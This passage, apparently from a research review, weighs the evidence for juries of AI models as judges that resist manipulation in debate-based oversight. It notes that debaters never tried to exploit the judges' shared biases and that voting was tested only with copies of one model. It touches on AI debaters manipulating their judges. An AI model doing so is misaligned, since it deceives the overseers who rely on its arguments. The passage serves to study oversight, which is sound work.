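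The evidence for juries as a defence against manipulation is therefore thin. Panels of different models did better after discussion, but no debater facing these panels tried to exploit the judges' shared biases. Carro's team tested voting only with copies of one model, so nobody yet knows whether different models would do better by voting than by discussing.
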